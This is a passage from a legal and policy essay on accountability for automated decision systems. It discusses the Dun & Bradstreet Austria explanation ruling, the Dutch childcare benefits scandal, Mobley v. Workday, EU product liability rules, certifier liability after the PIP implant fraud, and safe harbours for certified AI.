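An Austrian phone company refused a customer, whom the courts call CK, a contract costing €10 a month because a credit agency's software had rated her a poor risk. The agency, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good, which was inconsistent with the refusal. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency had not explained enough. The agency disclosed nothing more, the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and CK went back to court.

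In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a woman had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not satisfy this right, because she could not be expected to follow either. The court did not accept complexity as an excuse for giving no explanation, and suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

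In the benefits case, the agency might tell the claimant that without one old address her score would have been 62 instead of 84. She could see at once that she had never lived there, and the vendor would have revealed almost nothing about its model.

This right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so the agency might reply that a caseworker made the decision. But in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score can count as an automated decision if someone else draws strongly on it. The rule would therefore probably still apply to the agency if the caseworker always follows the fraud score.

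### The regulator as a confidential reader

Dun & Bradstreet also claimed that a fuller explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court of Justice ruled that a company making this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied people access whenever it would expose a trade secret. The Court found that rule invalid under EU law because the interests must be weighed case by case.

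A regulator that reads the secret material can check whether the company's explanation is true, which CK could not do for herself. The company's account had looked plausible until the Vienna court compared it with her credit profile and found that the two contradicted each other. The authority's staff have the power to demand whatever information they need and must keep it confidential, even after they leave. METR, by contrast, had to negotiate access to Anthropic's unredacted reports, and Anthropic could have withdrawn that access.

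*Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), published by NTIA, a technology agency in the US Commerce Department, notes that several federal authorities had trouble telling whether "black box" systems complied with the law. One group that commented on the report wanted regulators to be able to thoroughly examine even models protected by trade secret law.

The Court of Justice held that CK is owed an explanation she can use to contest the decision, even if a regulator has reviewed the file. The authority decides which details she may see, but it cannot simply tell her that everything is in order. This is a sensible limit on delegation, because the authority can test whether the vendor's records are consistent, but only the claimant would know that she had never lived at the address in them.

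She also has to trust that the authority understood what it read, and an authority with many complaints and few statisticians may not have understood it. Delay is another problem. After her first court victory, CK waited more than five years for the ruling, in a dispute over €10 a month. A regulator could save time on later complaints by reusing what it learned about a score, although it would still have to weigh each person's interests separately.

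### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A real version of the benefits case happened in the Netherlands, where for more than a decade the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents who received childcare benefit as fraudsters. It often demanded that they repay a whole year's benefit, or several years', because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Many owed tens of thousands of euros they didn't have.

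From 2013 the authority scored applications with a risk model that learned from past cases, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. For part of this time, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. According to Amnesty International, the officials received no explanation of why a score was high, so they had to check applications without knowing what problem to look for.

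The model was only part of the cause. Fraud investigators also singled out whole groups of parents because they used a particular childminding agency. The ruinous demands came from a strict reading of the law, which officials applied to people regardless of how they had been identified. Removing nationality from the model would have affected who was harmed more than how severe the harm was. An auditor who tested only the software could have missed the legal interpretation that caused the worst harm.

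Several bodies found parts of the problem over several years.

| When | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | National Ombudsman | Criticised the treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation |
| From 2018 | Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, and a few members of parliament | Dug out internal documents and kept asking questions |
| October 2019 | Council of State, the highest administrative court | Abandoned the strict reading of the law that it had upheld for years |
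| July 2020 | Data Protection Authority | Found that the tax authority had used nationality unlawfully, including in the risk model |
| December 2020 | Parliamentary committee | Called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" and criticised ministers, officials, parliament and judges |

The tax authority ran the model itself, so trade secrecy was not an obstacle here. Yet the data protection regulator, which had the legal power to demand the details, reported three years after the ombudsman and only after the affair had become a national scandal. The ombudsman could not punish anyone, but he spotted the problem much earlier because parents had complained to him. The courts were the most powerful forum, but for years judges ruled against the parents who went to them.

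Politicians bore most of the consequences. A junior finance minister resigned in December 2019, and the whole government resigned in January 2021. But Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the election two months later and stayed in office until 2024. The Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its use of nationality, which moved public money from one part of the state to another. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation, partly because Dutch law gives the state immunity for such acts.

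The government offered each affected parent at least €30,000 and has recognised more than 40,000 of them. Those who had lost more had to prove it in a separate procedure, and many waited years. Some who asked for their files received pages that were mostly blacked out. Compensation could not restore a marriage or a lost home. The national statistics office found that about 2,000 children of affected parents had been placed in care, although its research did not establish that the debts had caused this. Compensation also did not depend on whether the model had flagged a parent, so receiving it did not tell parents whether their nationality had counted against them.

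### *Mobley v. Workday*: suing the vendor

The Dutch parents at least knew which authority to blame. Job applicants often face hundreds of employers that use the same supplier.

Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' websites that ran on software from the American company Workday. He says that every employer turned him down, once less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers, claiming that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that discrimination law applies to employers and employment agencies, and that it was neither.

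In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the case continue on the theory that Workday could be the employers' agent, because they had allegedly handed the job of rejecting candidates over to it. At the hearing, she had asked about a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically black college. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer who didn't know about this could not be liable for intentional discrimination. It seemed to Lin that nobody would be liable unless the vendor could be.

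This is the best legal answer so far to the problem of many hands. An employer that delegates a decision remains responsible for it, and the company that takes it over becomes responsible too. The benefits agency's vendor could face a similar argument if its score in effect decides who loses money, although different laws govern public benefits.

The theory has survived several challenges. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join the age claim as a group. HR Dive (2026) reports that in March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that part of the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants. In June she let claims under California law proceed, even for people who lived and applied elsewhere. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that these applicants could rely on the allegation that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California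 headquarters.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for further nationwide classes. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that two companies built the three features in dispute, and that each employer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

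Some of Workday's arguments are strong. It says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined the case against it. It also says that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that did not. If so, something other than the software may explain the rejections. But it is hard to blame applicants for not knowing which employers had switched the feature on. Workday also points out that the data its opponents obtained does not include anyone's age, which makes age discrimination hard to prove whether or not it happened. A compulsory audit could help if the law required employers to record which applicants the software had scored and to let an auditor compare the results by age.

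The case also shows a danger in leaving claims to a regulator. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal workplace discrimination law, supported Mobley early on. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that in April 2025 President Trump told the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop relying on disparate impact, the theory that a practice can be unlawful because of its effects even if nobody intended to discriminate. Most of Mobley's case rests on that theory. He could continue without the government because Congress had given individuals the right to sue.

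### Europe's new product liability rules

Discrimination law covers only some kinds of harm. The European Union has rewritten its rules on defective products, which cover physical injury and property damage. The revised Product Liability Directive will apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. Liability is strict, so a victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless.

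Proving a defect in secret software would be nearly impossible without help, so the directive gives claimants a way to get evidence from the developer. If a hospital patient reacts badly after a program recommends the wrong dose of a drug, she must first present enough evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the developer to disclose the evidence it has, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The judge must take steps to protect trade secrets, and can ask the developer to present the material in a form people can understand.

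If the developer refuses to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the technology is so complex that proving her case is still excessively difficult after she has seen the evidence, she has to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely, and the court then presumes it. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. If several companies are liable for the same damage, she can claim all of it from any one of them.

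This makes secrecy a risk rather than an advantage, as a licence requirement does. It also makes audit reports important evidence. A developer that received a report of dangerous dosing errors and did nothing would have to disclose that report. A clean report would help the developer less, because liability depends on whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect, and a careful developer can still sell an unsafe product. It might support the defence that nobody could have discovered the fault with the scientific knowledge of the time, though some countries limit that defence.

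The directive would do little for the benefits claimant. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data files, but not lost income by itself or discrimination. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in other AI cases, but in 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. The AI Act's high-risk rules have also been postponed, and until they apply, a victim cannot use a breach of them to get the presumption of a defect.

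### When the certifier was wrong

An audit also adds another party that might be held responsible for harm. If an auditor approves a dangerous system, the people it harms may want to sue the auditor, especially if the developer has gone bankrupt.

Women with faulty breast implants tried this. A French company, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), secretly filled its implants with cheap industrial silicone and sold them to several hundred thousand women worldwide. The German firm TÜV Rheinland, PIP's notified body under EU law, certified the company's quality system. TÜV Rheinland's inspectors visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, and every visit was announced in advance. PIP's workers hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors came. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, and PIP collapsed soon afterwards.

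Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that inspecting PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that something might be wrong. The court left the question of whether patients could claim compensation to national law. Schmitt lost in Germany, although the highest civil court there later accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients. In France, an appeal court held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The firm says PIP deceived it too.

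The same certifier won in one country and lost in another over the same fraud. By then, EU law required surprise visits to medical device manufacturers, which probably protect more patients than the lawsuits did. The question of certifiers' liability will also arise under the AI Act, which requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance in most cases but does not specify when people harmed by a certified system can claim on it.

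There is a serious argument against making auditors pay for everything they miss. In 1931 New York's highest court refused to hold accountants liable for mere negligence to a lender who had relied on their work, because one slip could expose them to unlimited claims from strangers. The court still allowed claims for fraud. An AI auditor might earn $1 million for examining a model that people use a billion times. If the auditor were liable for every resulting injury, no insurer would cover it, and the few qualified firms might give up the work.

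An auditor that is liable only to its client has little reason to protect the public. In a 2025 letter that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quotes, the California Chamber of Commerce and others wanted auditors to face "reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct and negligence. A reasonable compromise would let victims sue an auditor that claimed to have done tests it had skipped, or that ignored clear warning signs. Damages would be capped, and the auditor would have to carry insurance up to the cap. An auditor that honestly reported three weeks of testing would not be liable for missing a problem that only a year of testing could reveal.

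### Should a certificate protect the developer?

According to the law firm Pillsbury, the first version of California's SB 813 would have given AI developers a defence in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage if their system held a certificate from a state-designated private body. The defence would not have covered harm that a developer caused through intentional misconduct. Neither the June 2026 version nor the enacted law includes the defence.

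Supporters of such a "safe harbour" have a good practical argument. A developer takes a risk by inviting an auditor in, because the report may later help somebody sue it. If audits are voluntary, the developer needs a reason to take that risk, and protection from lawsuits provides one while costing the state nothing. A safe harbour might also produce more consistent standards than juries would, since one jury may blame a company for omitting a precaution that another considers pointless. Since 2018, Ohio has given a comparable defence to companies that follow recognised cybersecurity standards but still suffer a data breach.

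The objection to a full defence is that it leaves victims to bear the losses from the certifier's mistakes. It would also give developers another reason to choose a lenient certifier. Under the first version of SB 813, a developer that was merely careless, for example by ignoring complaints after certification, could apparently still have used the defence.

American courts have taken both approaches to medical products. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients generally cannot sue under state law over a medical device's safety if the device passed the Food and Drug Administration's strictest review. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a musician who had lost an arm after an injection sue the drug's maker, even though the agency had approved the warning label. The majority observed that the agency had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, that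 manufacturers know more about their products, and that lawsuits uncover dangers the regulator has missed. All three points apply at least as strongly to AI, where the certifier would be a private firm with far less testing experience than the agency.

Texas has a narrower safe harbour. Under its AI law, in force since January 2026, a company has a defence against the state's attorney general if it discovered the violation through its own testing. The company therefore benefits from finding faults, whereas under a certificate scheme it benefits from having none on record.

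Courts could still treat a certificate as evidence that the developer had taken reasonable care over the risks the auditor examined, and let the victim rebut it. The developer would lose this benefit if it had withheld information from the auditor or later made an important change to the system. An audit of the fraud score's average error rate would not help the developer against a claimant whose file contained another person's address, because the auditor had not looked for that kind of mistake.
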